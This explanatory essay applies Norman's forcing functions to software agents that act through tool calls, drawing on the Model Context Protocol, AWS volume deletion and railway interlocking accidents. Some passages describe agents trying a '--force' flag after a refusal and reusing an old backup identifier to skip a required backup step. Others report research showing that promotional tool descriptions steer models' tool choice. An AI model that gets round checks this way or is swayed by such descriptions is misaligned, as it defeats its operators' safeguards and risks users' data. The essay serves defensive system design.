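# Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts as forcing functions for software agents

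## What is a forcing function, and what does it act on when the user is a software agent?

A forcing function is a constraint built into a device or system that makes a wrong or premature action impossible, or at least hard, instead of warning against it. In a car with an automatic gearbox, for example, the driver cannot move the lever out of Park without pressing the brake pedal. Designers and safety engineers have long used such constraints on people, and engineers can now use them on software agents too. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools, often many in a row. An agent with access to a company's cloud account can delete a disk before anyone has copied its contents. Instructing the agent to copy them first may not prevent this, but a system that refuses the deletion until a copy exists will, as long as the agent has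 no other way to delete the disk.

### Norman's interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts

The usual definitions come from Don Norman, a cognitive scientist who first published them in 1988 and revised them in 2013. Chapter 4 of *The Design of Everyday Things, Revised and Expanded Edition* covers four kinds of constraint (physical, cultural, semantic and logical). Norman counts forcing functions among the physical constraints and describes them as situations in which "failure at one stage prevents the next step from happening". In his simplest example, a driver cannot start a car without the key, or the card or phone that now replaces it. He then borrows the terms interlock, lock-in and lockout from safety engineering.

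An interlock makes operations happen in the proper order. A user can open a microwave oven at any time, but its interlock cuts the power as soon as the door opens, so nobody can reach in while it is running. Norman (2002), in the reprint of the first edition, describes a more elaborate interlock on a Nissan van whose fuel door lay in the path of the sliding passenger door. Nissan added a bar that blocks the sliding door. The driver must move the bar into its blocking position before taking off the fuel cap, and must move it back before shutting the fuel door. Norman comments that Nissan needed this interlock only because it had put the fuel door in a bad place, a point to consider before adding any interlock.

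The 2013 edition also classifies the dead man's switch as an interlock. A train runs only while the driver holds down a spring-loaded control, so it stops if the driver dies or loses control and lets go. The switch is a slightly odd fit for the category because it enforces a continuous condition rather than an order of steps.

A lock-in keeps an operation active until the user has properly finished it. Norman's example is the message that appears when someone tries to quit a program with unsaved work. He finds it so dependable that he no longer saves before quitting and saves from the prompt instead. Users can still discard their work, but they have to do so deliberately. In 1988, Norman could only propose such a lock-in, a "soft" power switch that would check for unsaved files before cutting the power, with an ordinary switch beside it as an override for special situations and software faults.

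A lockout keeps people out of a dangerous place or prevents an event. People fleeing a fire tend to run down the stairs, past the ground floor and into the basement, where the fire may trap them. Fire laws in the United States therefore forbid a simple passage from the ground floor to the basement, and many public buildings have a gate across the stairs at the ground floor.

The three categories overlap. Norman calls the pin of a fire extinguisher an interlock in the first edition and a lockout in the revised edition. Either label is defensible, since the pin imposes an order (pull, then squeeze) and prevents an accidental discharge.

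Norman warns that any forcing function can be a nuisance in normal use, and that many people will deliberately disable one that is, which also removes its protection. Some train drivers and machine operators tied down the dead man's switch or put a heavy weight on the pedal. Designers responded with switches that need moderate pressure, switches that the operator has to press and release repeatedly, and systems that require the operator to respond to questions. Norman's example of a good balance is the stair gate, which makes people notice that they are leaving the ground floor but doesn't annoy them so much that they prop it open. In the first edition he adds that a forcing function should work reliably and should distinguish errors from legitimate exceptions, such as an ordinary trip to the basement for a box of paper.

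Norman is even more critical of instructions. Nintendo's manual for its 1980s games console required players to switch the power off before changing a cartridge. Norman watched his child comply for several days and then forget when called to dinner. He concluded, "If order is important, there should be a forcing function," and thought the manufacturer should otherwise drop the instruction.

### How an agent acts

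Norman's devices act on hands, feet and whole bodies. A software agent has no body, so a designer needs to know what its actions consist of before trying to block any.

A software agent acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model, with an operation's name and its arguments, which other software executes or refuses. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract between the model and the application around it, and states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application gives the model a list of available tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model then produces a request, for instance an operation called `delete_volume` with the identifier of one disk. The harness, which is the program that runs the model, passes the request to whatever software can perform the operation, usually a server. It then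 adds the result or refusal to the conversation, generally as text, and the model uses that text to produce its next step.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of an open standard for connecting models to outside software, describes the same route. It calls the harness's end of the connection the client, and a call travels from model to client to server and back. Some tools have no separate server. Anthropic notes that a command shell or a text editor, for example, can run inside the application itself, and the harness is then the last software that can check a call before it takes effect.

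A refusal therefore reaches an agent, if at all, as a message. The protocol has two kinds. A tool execution error is an ordinary result with an `isError` flag and text describing what went wrong. A protocol error reports a malformed request or an unknown tool, and clients may pass it on to the model but need not. The difference matters because a model can use the text to recover. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for programmers who build such servers, gives an example in which a model asks for a nonexistent note called "drafts". The server's refusal lists the one identifier that does exist, and the model can retry with it. The guide advises putting the recovery hint in the text because "it is the only thing the model has to work with". The protocol's maintainers had already applied this reasoning to badly formed arguments. Model Context Protocol's *Input Validation Errors as Tool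 Execution Errors*, a proposal they have since adopted, reclassified such failures so that the explanation would reach the model's context window, the text that the model can take into account. The maintainers expected agents to finish more tasks without human help as a result.

When a forcing function acts on a software agent, blocking the action and explaining the block are separate pieces of work. A person at a closed gate can see the gate, the stairs beyond it and the exit to one side. An agent whose call fails without a readable reason is also blocked, but has little information to help it find the proper step.

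### Prompt, harness or server

Because a call passes through several pieces of software, a designer can put a constraint in the prompt, in the harness or on the server.

A constraint in the prompt is a written instruction, such as "always back up before deleting", and is the equivalent of Nintendo's manual. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes the files in which users write standing instructions as "context, not enforced configuration". It recommends keeping each file under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence, and it warns that the model may pick arbitrarily between two conflicting instructions. A tool's description is the same kind of constraint. The server's owner writes it, but the model receives it as more text, and nothing stops a call that disregards it.

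The harness can do more, because every call passes through it. Claude Code lets users attach hooks, small scripts that run at set moments, including just before a tool call. In Anthropic's worked example, the agent tries to run `rm -rf`, a shell command that deletes a folder and everything in it. The script denies the command, and the harness blocks the call and shows the model the reason. The script allows the removal of a single file. A harness can also stop and ask a person, which the Model Context Protocol recommends for sensitive operations.

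However, a harness guards only the calls that go through it. A different program with the same password can reach the server without triggering the hook. Norman's warning about nuisance also applies, but here the person irritated is the developer, who owns the configuration and can easily delete a hook that blocks harmless commands several times a day.

A constraint on the server applies to every caller, whatever harness or model it uses. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs and implement access controls. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, likewise wants ownership checked on every call and limits enforced "somewhere you control", without relying on the agent to behave well. In its example GitHub system, the agent's server can only read, and a separate job with its own permissions does the writing. A gateway also controls which tools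 the agent can see, and hiding a tool is a lockout in Norman's terms.

Hiding a tool works less well as an interlock, because the 2026 specification forbids a server to vary its list of tools as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. On a plain reading, a server that follows this rule can't hide the deletion tool until the agent has made a backup. It has to list the tool from the start and refuse calls made before the backup.

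*A Taxonomy of Forcing Functions for Addressing Human Errors in Human-machine Interaction* (Wan and Bolton, 2021) distinguishes "hard" from "soft" forcing functions for human users. A hard one prevents the wrong action through the system itself, while a soft one only makes the error less likely, through signs, displays, training or rules. Applied to agents, this distinction makes a line in a prompt soft and a hook or a server's refusal hard. Wan and Bolton note that a system that permits fewer actions also leaves its users less room to improvise when something unforeseen happens. They add that soft measures can accompany hard ones, for instance to explain why a constraint is there. An agent's designer can combine the two by stating the required order of actions in the prompt and enforcing it on the server.

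### States and guards

A server can refuse a call for coming too early only if it keeps a record of what has already happened. Engineers usually describe this record as a state machine, which is a set of states and the operations that may move the system from one to another. A table can represent the state machine by listing either the next state or a refusal for each pair of state and operation. A guard is the condition that must hold before the server accepts an operation in a given state.

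Amazon's cloud service, AWS, has a small working example. It rents out virtual disks, called volumes, which customers attach to virtual servers. According to *DeleteVolume*, AWS's reference page for the deletion call, a volume can be deleted only when its state is `available`, meaning that it isn't attached to a server. Two states are enough to describe this rule, ignoring the few minutes that a deletion can take.

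| State of the volume | Request to detach | Request to delete |
|---|---|---|
| `in-use` | Server executes it; the volume becomes `available` | Server refuses |
| `available` | Server refuses | Server executes it; the volume is gone |

The guard on deletion, "state = `available`", works as an interlock because a resource that is `in-use` must be detached before it can be deleted.

A guard is only as reliable as the record it checks. In *An EBS volume I have won't detach or force detach*, a thread on AWS's help forum, a user describes a volume created in 2009 that AWS refused to delete because it was `in-use` and refused to detach because it was `available`. Apparently the two operations checked records that disagreed, so each refusal was correct according to its own record, and the user was stuck.

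The AWS guard is also easy to satisfy. An agent can delete a volume in use by detaching it first, because both calls are permitted in that order, and the guard never checks whether a copy of the data exists.

Suppose a company wants a stricter state machine for the same job. Its service has a `make_backup` operation, which copies the volume, and a `verify_backup` operation, which checks the copy and returns a token, a single-use value that the server issues as proof that a step was done. `schedule_delete` requires that token and schedules the data to be destroyed after seven days. Until then, `cancel_delete` can cancel the deletion. No agent can call `purge`, the operation that destroys the data, because only the service's clock can run it when the seven days are over. Finally, `delete_backup` removes the copy, which someone will eventually want to do but which shouldn't happen too soon.

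Wan and Bolton's method for choosing between forcing functions helps to explain why such a design needs more than one kind. Let *A* be the set of actions in the correct task and *B* the set of actions in the error. If *B* ⊆ *A*, no list of forbidden actions can separate the error from the task, so only an interlock will work. If *B* contains an action outside *A*, a lockout on that action is enough, and Wan and Bolton would generally prefer it as the least restrictive choice. For the agent here, the correct task is {`make_backup`, `verify_backup`, `schedule_delete`}. An agent that destroys the data at once would have to call `purge`, which is not in the set, so the company can lock out `purge`. An agent that skips the backup calls only `schedule_delete`, which is in the set. The company cannot forbid that call without making the task impossible, so it has to make the call depend on the earlier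 steps.

Wan and Bolton treat skipped steps a little differently, by comparing the skipped activity with whatever follows it. The sets {`make_backup`, `verify_backup`} and {`schedule_delete`} share no elements, so by their method a lockout on `schedule_delete` would count as sufficient. But the lockout would have to lift once the agent had verified the backup, and a lockout that lifts when an earlier step is complete functions as an interlock.

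## What becomes of Norman's four constraints when the interface is text?

Forcing functions are a type of physical constraint, one of Norman's four kinds of constraint. He explains the four kinds with a fifteen-piece Lego toy of a police motorcycle and its rider. Only two pairs of pieces are identical, but others differ only in colour, so shape alone doesn't determine where every piece goes. Norman gave the pieces to people who had never seen the finished toy, without telling them it was a motorcycle, and they all put it together without difficulty.

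A physical constraint limits what is possible. The toy's windscreen, for example, fits in only one place. A semantic constraint depends on the meaning of the situation. The rider must face forward because a backward-facing rider makes no sense, and the windscreen must go in front of him to protect his face. Cultural constraints are learned conventions. The three lights are physically interchangeable, but red is the standard colour for a brake light, so the red one goes at the back. A logical constraint follows from what is already in place. Many builders didn't know where the blue light belonged, but by then it was the last piece and only one position was free.

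A builder could physically have put the red light on the front. Norman (1999) applied this difference to computer screens in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, using all the kinds of constraint except the semantic. A user cannot move the cursor off the screen, which is a physical constraint. A user who has to click on five places but can see only four will infer that the fifth is out of view and scroll down to it, which is a logical constraint. The scroll bar is a convention, which is a cultural constraint. In Norman's view, people cannot ignore physical constraints but can violate logical and cultural ones, though these are useful for guidance.

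In much of the article, Norman criticizes designers who draw a button and claim to have made clicking possible. He points out that the user could always click anywhere on the screen. The drawing only suggests that a click there will do something, and only to people who know the convention. Even when the cursor changes from an arrow to a hand, the mouse button works as before. Locking the mouse button whenever the wrong cursor appeared would be a real constraint, though he calls it "somewhat ponderous".

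The same test works for an agent, whose interface is almost entirely text. A model can usually write a request for any operation with any arguments, just as a user can click on any pixel. The test is what happens to a request that the constraint should have excluded.

### What an agent cannot express, or a server will not execute

The simplest physical constraint on an agent is a missing tool. In the volume service, no agent has a tool for `purge`. A model may still request it, perhaps after seeing the name in documentation, and the request will fail as long as the server cannot run `purge` for an agent. A server that leaves the tool off its list but still runs it when called by name has only hidden it. The Model Context Protocol lets a server vary its list by the caller's authorization, so the company could show `delete_backup` only to agents with permission to clean up old copies. The server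 would still have to check that permission on each call.

A schema can also leave a choice out. If `schedule_delete` accepts a volume and a token but has no argument for the waiting time, an agent has no way to request deletion in five minutes. This resembles Norman's example of a computer form that accepts characters only in designated fields. But the schema reaches the model as text, so it constrains the agent only if some software checks the request against it. Some model providers can restrict a model's output to what the schema permits. Otherwise, the server has to check the request.

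The remaining case is a request that is well formed but comes too early, which the server has to refuse. Norman notes that a physical constraint is more useful when people can see it in advance, because otherwise it stops them only after they have tried the wrong action. An agent can read the tool list and the schemas before it acts, but it learns that a call will be refused only by making it, unless the tool's description mentions the rule. An agent that ignores the refusal and repeats the call is refused again, which wastes some time but leaves the volume intact.

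### Names, descriptions and the choice of tool

For an agent, semantic constraints are the meanings of names, descriptions and error messages. A model that understands what `delete_backup` does has a reason not to call it while the original volume is awaiting destruction. But if the model misreads the name, or reads it correctly and calls the operation anyway, the name won't stop the server from executing the call.

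A semantic constraint is also less reliable in text than in Lego. The shape that makes the toy windscreen look like a windscreen also makes it work as one. A tool's description is separate from its code, and the server's owner can write anything in it. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of changing descriptions in 258 cases. Each case had a user's request, one suitable tool, and a second tool that did the same thing and differed only in its description and a number at the end of its name. The study tested both orders, since models tend to favour whichever tool comes first. In one version, the second tool's description had an added sentence that called it "the most effective function for this purpose" and urged its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio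 of about 7.5 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the ratio was 7.8 to 1. Claiming that the function was "actively maintained" produced ratios of 4.3 to 1 and 1.8 to 1 respectively.

Those models are now old. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five newer ones: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. They used 50 requests for each of five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, and offered the model two, three or five tools that could all do the job. Within each main comparison, the tools differed in just one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameter schema. To separate the effect of wording from that of order, Li and colleagues fitted a conditional logit model, in which the probability of choosing tool *i* is

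Pr(*i*) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ)

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool has the more common wording (or, for descriptions, the fuller one) and 0 otherwise. β is the effect of that wording, and γᵢ is the effect of being in position *i* on the list. When GPT-5.4 mini chose among three email tools, β for the schema was 4.13. Since e^4.13 ≈ 62, the odds of the model choosing a tool with a field named `to` over one with a field named `recipient_id` were about 62 to 1, ignoring position.

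In the three-tool comparisons, 23 of 28 estimated effects were distinguishable from zero for schemas, 21 of 30 for descriptions, and only 6 of 29 for tool names. All 21 of those description effects favoured the text that explained parameters or return values. When tools differed only in name, the models often chose by position. With two tools for placing an order, all five models picked the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials.

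The models seem to use a schema to judge whether a tool suits the request, roughly as Norman's builders did with the windscreen. They were not simply attracted to familiar words. When `to` was renamed `receiver`, a word that appeared in none of the requests, the tool still got 35% to 51% of the choices in two-tool trials, but it got only 1% to 10% when the field was renamed `recipient_id`. Li and colleagues think the models took `recipient_id` to mean some kind of account number, whereas the request contained an email address. Giving both fields the same explanatory description removed the drop. In another test, the user wanted a copy of the email to go to someone else, and only one tool had a `cc` field. All five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second.

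The evidence on safety is indirect. Every tool in the main comparisons could serve the request, and Li and colleagues did not execute any calls. Neither experiment measured how often a model calls a destructive tool despite a warning in its description. But the results give a designer some reason for concern. Suppose the company adds `schedule_delete` and keeps an older `delete_volume` tool that destroys the data immediately. The old tool requires only the volume's identifier, which the user has supplied, while the new one also requires a token that the user never mentioned. If models tend to choose tools whose parameters match the request, some may well choose `delete_volume`, so removing it is safer than describing it as obsolete.

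Misreading an error message does less harm. The agent may retry with another wrong value or give up, but the server has still rejected the original request.

### Conventions, and the hints that tools declare

People learn conventions from other people, and a language model learns them from its training text. In command-line programs, `--dry-run` usually means "show what would happen without doing it", and `--force` usually means "skip the safety checks". In HTTP, GET is meant to retrieve something without changing it, and DELETE is meant to remove it. These conventions can keep an agent from doing damage, but only if both the agent and the software's author follow them.

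Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) showed in *BiasBusters* that training can create a preference of this sort. They trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens saturated with information about one of five language-identification services that could do the same job. The model chose that service in 0.6% of requests before the training, 12.2% after a third of it, and 12.8% by the end. This was still below the 20% that an even split would give, so exposure was only part of the explanation. Several of the larger models they tested also tended to favour the same services as one another, perhaps because their training data overlap.

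An agent can do damage by following a convention that the server doesn't. Suppose it tries to test a deletion safely by calling `schedule_delete` with an extra argument, `dry_run: true`, which the company never implemented. Tool schemas accept undeclared arguments by default, so a lax server may ignore the argument and schedule the deletion for real. Adding the argument was careful by the standards of the agent's training, but it made matters worse. The company can prevent the mistake by setting `additionalProperties` to false in the schema and having the server reject any request that doesn't conform. The `--force` convention has the opposite problem, because an agent that has learned it may try the flag after a refusal.

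Conventions also go out of date. The yellow headlight on Norman's motorcycle made sense when yellow was a standard headlight colour in parts of Europe, but it now puzzles builders. The conventions a model learns in training similarly date from before that training ended.

The Model Context Protocol tries to turn some of this shared understanding into explicit labels. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a post by the protocol's maintainers, sets out their default values and what the client, or harness, might do with them:

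| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if the server omits it | Possible use by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | true | Warn before the call |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside entities | true | Examine the output for untrusted content |

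A client that follows the defaults treats any unannotated tool as potentially destructive. This is sensible, but if the company forgets to annotate `cancel_delete`, the client may stop and ask a person before letting the agent use it to save the data.

The Model Context Protocol specification of July 2026, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as final, requires clients to consider tool annotations untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. The protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, a reference page for programmers, adds that clients should never decide how to use a tool based on the hints in these annotations if the server is untrusted. It also warns that none of the hints is guaranteed to describe the tool faithfully.

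Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to make every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients in practice trust any installed server and make no finer distinction. The maintainers warn that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete files, and that anyone who needs a guarantee should get it from network controls or a sandbox (an environment that limits what a program can reach).

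Even accurate hints from a trusted server couldn't enforce a backup before a deletion, because they are fixed labels on individual tools. `schedule_delete` has the same `destructiveHint` whether or not a backup exists. The hints also can't indicate that the company can reverse the operation for seven days. The maintainers acknowledge that a tool's risk depends on what else is in the session, and a working group on annotations plans to consider whether the software should evaluate some of them when the tool is called.

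### When the next step needs an identifier from the last one

Logical constraints look more promising for enforcing order. An agent cannot verify a backup without specifying which one, and the backup has no identifier until `make_backup` creates it. The order follows from the data, so nobody has to write it as a rule.

This pattern has become more important with the current protocol. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of sessions, which had let a server connect an agent's successive calls. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues an identifier, or handle, and the agent sends it back as an ordinary argument. In the protocol's example, `create_basket` returns the identifier of a new shopping basket, and `add_item` requires it. The model has to keep track of the identifier, and if a long conversation pushes it out of the text the model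 can see, the agent may create a second basket, or in the volume service a second backup, which costs money but doesn't destroy anything.

According to Norman, people can violate logical constraints, as when a plumber finishes a tap with one washer left over. Whether an agent can violate this one depends first on whether it can guess the identifier. If the service numbers its backups in sequence, an agent that has seen `backup-1041` can try `backup-1042`, which may belong to a different volume. The Model Context Protocol therefore advises servers to use identifiers that show no internal structure. For servers that don't authenticate their callers, it suggests long random values such as version 4 UUIDs, which contain 122 random bits and so have about 5 × 10^36 possible values. A made-up identifier will then almost certainly fail, since even an agent that made a billion guesses a second for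 a year would have roughly a 6 in 10^21 chance of finding one particular backup.

Randomness doesn't help if the agent can find a real identifier elsewhere, such as in a log, a list of existing backups or a message from another agent. The protocol's guidance partly addresses this with the principle that, on a server that authenticates callers, a handle is "a name, not a capability". Knowing a backup's identifier should not entitle the caller to use it, so the server should check the caller's authorization every time. This would stop an agent from another company, but the company's own agent could still find the identifier of last month's backup and submit it to `verify_backup` to avoid making a new one. The agent has permission to use the old backup, and the copy is intact, but it lacks the past month's data.

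Logical constraints therefore hold against an uncooperative agent only as far as the server checks them, and once the server checks them, they are physical constraints in Norman's sense. An identifier shows only that somebody once made a backup. To establish that the backup is suitable, `verify_backup` must also check which volume it came from and when the agent made it.

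## How does railway signalling prevent moves made in the wrong order?

Railway engineers have built checks of this kind since the 1850s, and accident investigators have recorded in detail how they fail. At a junction, movable rails called points send a train onto one track or another, and a signal shows the driver whether to proceed. If a signalman clears the signal before setting the points, or moves the points after clearing it, the train may take the wrong track, hit another train or come off the rails.

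On early railways, workers relied on care and a rule book to keep the points and signals in agreement. In 1856, John Saxby patented a mechanism that moved the two together. Around 1860, at Kentish Town in London, Austin Chambers built a frame that enforced the order of moves by keeping each lever locked until the one before it had finished its stroke. Inspectors from the Board of Trade, the government department that approved new passenger lines, pressed companies to adopt interlocking.

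The inspectors got their legal power after an accident near Armagh, in Ireland. On 12 June 1889, a crowded Sunday school excursion train stalled on a hill. The crew divided it and took the front part on. The rear part, which they had not braked adequately, ran back down the hill into the following train, and 80 people died. Interlocking would not have prevented the accident, since nobody had set points or signals in the wrong order. Eleven weeks later, the UK Parliament's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* let the Board of Trade order any railway company to interlock its points and signals. The Board could also order the block system, which keeps two trains out of the same stretch of line. The Act required nothing until the Board issued an order, and an order could include exceptions.

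### Three levers and four permitted positions

In a traditional signal box, rods and wires connect a row of levers to the points and signals outside. In one common design, each lever also moves a flat steel bar with notches cut in its edge. A small sliding piece sits between two such bars. It is slightly longer than the gap, so one end must always be in a notch. When the signalman pulls the first lever, its bar pushes the piece sideways into the second bar's notch, holding the second bar still. If the second bar has already moved, its notch is out of line, so the piece cannot slide and the first lever will not move.

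In a simple example, a main line has one branch. Lever P works the points, which lead to the main line when P is in its normal position (0) and to the branch when the signalman has pulled it (1). Lever M clears the signal for the main line, and lever B clears the signal for the branch. Three levers with two positions each have 2³ = 8 combinations.

| P | M | B | What it would mean | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
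| 0 | 0 | 0 | Points to main line, both signals at danger | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Points to main line, main signal clear | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Points to main line, branch signal clear | No |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Points to main line, both signals clear | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Points to branch, both signals at danger | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Points to branch, branch signal clear | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Points to branch, main signal clear | No |
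| 1 | 1 | 1 | Points to branch, both signals clear | No |

Two rules produce this result: if M = 1 then P = 0, and if B = 1 then P = 1. The frame needs no separate lock between the two signals, because clearing both would require the points to be in two positions at once. Engineers record such rules in a locking table, which lists the conditions for moving each lever.

| Lever | Condition for pulling it | Condition for returning it |
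|---|---|---|
| M | P normal | None |
| B | P pulled | None |
| P | M and B normal | M and B normal |

Suppose the signalman has cleared the main signal, so that (P, M, B) = (0, 1, 0). Pulling P would give (1, 1, 0), which the frame prevents, so the points cannot move. With the branch signal clear, returning P would give (0, 0, 1), which the frame also prevents. In either case the signalman can move only the clear signal's lever, and can always return that signal to danger.

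These permitted combinations determine the order of moves. To change from a clear main line to a clear branch, the signalman has to move each of the three levers once. Of the 3! = 6 possible orders, only one passes entirely through permitted combinations: return M, pull P, pull B. The frame enforces this order by making the wrong intermediate positions impossible, without a list of steps or a record of what the signalman did earlier.

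Real frames are much larger. The biggest still in use, at Severn Bridge Junction in Shrewsbury, has 180 levers, though most are now out of service. That many levers could be set in 2¹⁸⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴, combinations, which is too many to list. Engineers therefore write the table rule by rule and may leave out a rule. Mathematical verification can reduce that risk.

### Checking the points and the train

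A lever's position doesn't prove that the points have moved, because a rod can break or a stone can stop them from closing. Engineers therefore added detectors at the points, which prevent the signal from clearing unless the rails have moved fully across.

At Hall Road, near Liverpool, in 1905, the points failed to close properly and the signalman could not clear the signal for an express. He worked the points back and forth three times and, when the signal still would not clear, waved a green flag at the driver. He had left the points leading into a siding, where the express hit an empty local train and 20 people died. The equipment had correctly stopped him from clearing the signal, but he could still send the train forward with a flag. Railways need some manual procedure for equipment failures, so that procedure has to include its own check of the points.

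A basic lever frame also takes no account of where the trains are. Track circuits, which American engineers introduced in the 1870s and British railways began to use around 1900, detect them. A small current runs along one rail, through a relay (an electrically operated switch) and back along the other rail. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the current, so the relay opens and holds the signal at danger. A broken wire or dead battery also opens the relay. Engineers call this design fail-safe because most faults stop trains unnecessarily instead of letting them proceed.

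The signals near Esher, in Surrey, used track circuits to prevent one clearance from serving two trains. According to the Ministry of Transport, most of them turned red after a train passed and stayed red, however far away the train was, until the signalman had returned the lever and pulled it again. The token in the volume service is likewise meant to prevent one verified backup from authorizing two deletions.

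Track circuits also allow route locking, which holds the points until an approaching train has cleared them. Ordinary lever locking releases the points as soon as the signalman returns the signal to danger, even if the train has passed the signal but not yet reached the points. At Hull Paragon station in 1927, a signalman returned a signal too early, which freed the points, and a colleague then moved them by mistake in front of the train. It collided head-on with another train, and 12 passengers died. The station had nearly every safety device of the time, but no track circuits at that spot.

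Approach locking deals with a train that has not yet reached the signal. Suppose a signaller clears the signal, then returns it to danger when a train is 300 metres away. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), braking at 0.5 m/s², the train needs v/a ≈ 56 seconds and v²/2a ≈ 772 metres to stop. It will run past the signal, so nobody should move the points beyond it yet. Approach locking holds those points for a fixed time after the signal returns to danger. If that time is two minutes, the train will by then either have stopped short of the signal or have passed it, in which case route locking holds the points. Simpler installations impose the delay every time a signaller cancels a clear signal, while others impose it only when track circuits detect an approaching train.

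The equipment cannot directly detect that the train has stopped, so it relies on a timer. The delay is reliable only if the assumptions about the train's speed and braking are correct. A server that uses a delay for safety depends on a similar assumption, such as how soon a person will notice a mistaken deletion.

### Relays and computers

During the twentieth century engineers replaced the steel bars with relays and, from the 1980s, with computers. Signallers now usually select a whole route, and the equipment moves the points, waits for the detectors to confirm their position and then clears the signal. Because signallers no longer carry out these steps themselves, they have fewer chances to do them in the wrong order.

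Relay and computer interlockings apply largely the same conditions as mechanical frames. A signal clears only if the points are in position, the track is free and no conflicting route is in use. In a mechanical frame, the lever doesn't move if these conditions aren't met, whereas in a relay or computer interlocking the signaller can press any button and the equipment ignores or rejects a request that fails them. A server refuses an agent's tool call in the same way.

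The places where faults can occur changed too. A mechanical frame's rules are in the shape of its bars, a relay interlocking's are in its wiring, and a computer interlocking's are in its program and data. An engineer can make a mistake in any of them, but a misplaced wire among thousands is hard to see.

### Quintinshill, 1915

Early on 22 May 1915, George Meakin, the night signalman at an isolated signal box near Gretna in Scotland, moved a northbound local train onto the southbound line so that late-running expresses could overtake it. The rules allowed this. His colleague James Tinsley arrived on that train to work the next shift. Minutes later Tinsley forgot about the local train, accepted a southbound troop train and cleared his signals for it. The troop train hit the local train, which was standing directly in front of the box, and about a minute later an express ran into the wreckage.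 Some 226 people died, most of them soldiers.

The levers were in a permitted combination. Once the local train had crossed over, nothing in the frame distinguished an occupied southbound line from an empty one. The railway relied on the signalmen to remember that the train was there, and had several rules to help them. They were supposed to place a metal collar on the lever of any signal protecting a blocked line, which would have reminded Tinsley not to pull it, and to warn the next signal box that the line was obstructed. They did neither, and both men admitted at the inquest that they did not use the collars regularly.

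Another rule required a member of the local train's crew to visit the box and check that the signalman had protected the train. Wilkinson (2020), in *The Quintinshill Disaster and Britain's Railways During the First World War*, recounts from the official report how the fireman, George Hutchinson, signed the register as a formality and left without checking. Tinsley was busy copying earlier entries in his own handwriting to hide the late shift change. Hutchinson's signature was supposed to confirm that the train was safe, but it showed only that he had come to the box.

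Lieutenant Colonel Edward Druitt, who investigated the accident for the Board of Trade, blamed the signalmen's lack of discipline. He also concluded that a track circuit would have prevented the accident by locking the signal levers, though Quintinshill had been a low priority for one because of its simple layout and the good view from the box. Wilkinson doubts that the report was fully independent, because Druitt seems to have relied heavily on the railway company's own enquiry. This is a good reason to be cautious about how much to blame the two men, but less of a reason to doubt the conclusion about the track circuit, which did not help the company.

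Like Tinsley, a busy signalman at Hawes Junction forgot a train in 1910, and so did an overworked one at Winwick in 1934. The rules at Quintinshill failed together because they all depended on people who were distracted or had stopped taking the rules seriously. Even the collar, a physical device, worked only if the signalman remembered to put it on.

### Clapham Junction, 1988

By 1988 the line through Clapham Junction, in south London, had the track circuits that Quintinshill lacked. On the morning of 12 December that year, a crowded train from Poole ran into the back of a stationary train from Basingstoke and then struck an empty train coming the other way. The crash killed 35 people and injured nearly 500, 69 of them seriously, according to the official inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989).

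Signal WF138, behind the Basingstoke train, worked automatically. When a train occupied the track beyond it, a relay should have opened and turned the signal red. During recent work on the signalling, staff disconnected an old wire at the relay but left it attached at the fuse, when they should have disconnected it at both ends. The loose end touched a metal terminal. Hidden explains that this fed current around the open relay, so WF138 did not go back to red while the train was on the track beyond it.

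WF138 was correctly designed to turn red whenever a train was beyond it, and the relay for that stretch of track was not at fault. Fail-safe design protects against a loss of current, but the stray wire supplied current that should not have been there, so the signal no longer depended on the relay. Hidden titled his chapter on the testing of the work "the failure of 'the last defence'".

A less serious accident in August 2017 suggests that the problem persists. A train leaving London Waterloo scraped along the side of another, but no one was killed. Modern Railways' *Informed Sources* attributes the accident to unauthorised changes that bypassed the interlocking. In *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch noted similarities with Clapham and worried that the industry was forgetting what it had learned. It also found that the project team had decided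 to secure the points in the correct position but had not done so. The people who maintain an interlock can disable it by accident, so their work needs its own checks.

### What carries over to software

A track circuit detects the train itself rather than relying on someone's report. In the volume service, `schedule_delete` could accept the agent's claim that a backup exists, but that would be about as reliable as Hutchinson's signature. It could use a database entry written when the agent verified the backup, which is better but may be out of date. Or it could look for the backup when it receives the request, which is closest to a track circuit, provided that the server refuses the deletion if the check fails. If the server treats a lack of response from the storage system as success, it has the same kind of fault that the wire caused at Clapham. Engineers can test the check by removing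 a backup from a test volume and confirming that the server refuses the deletion.

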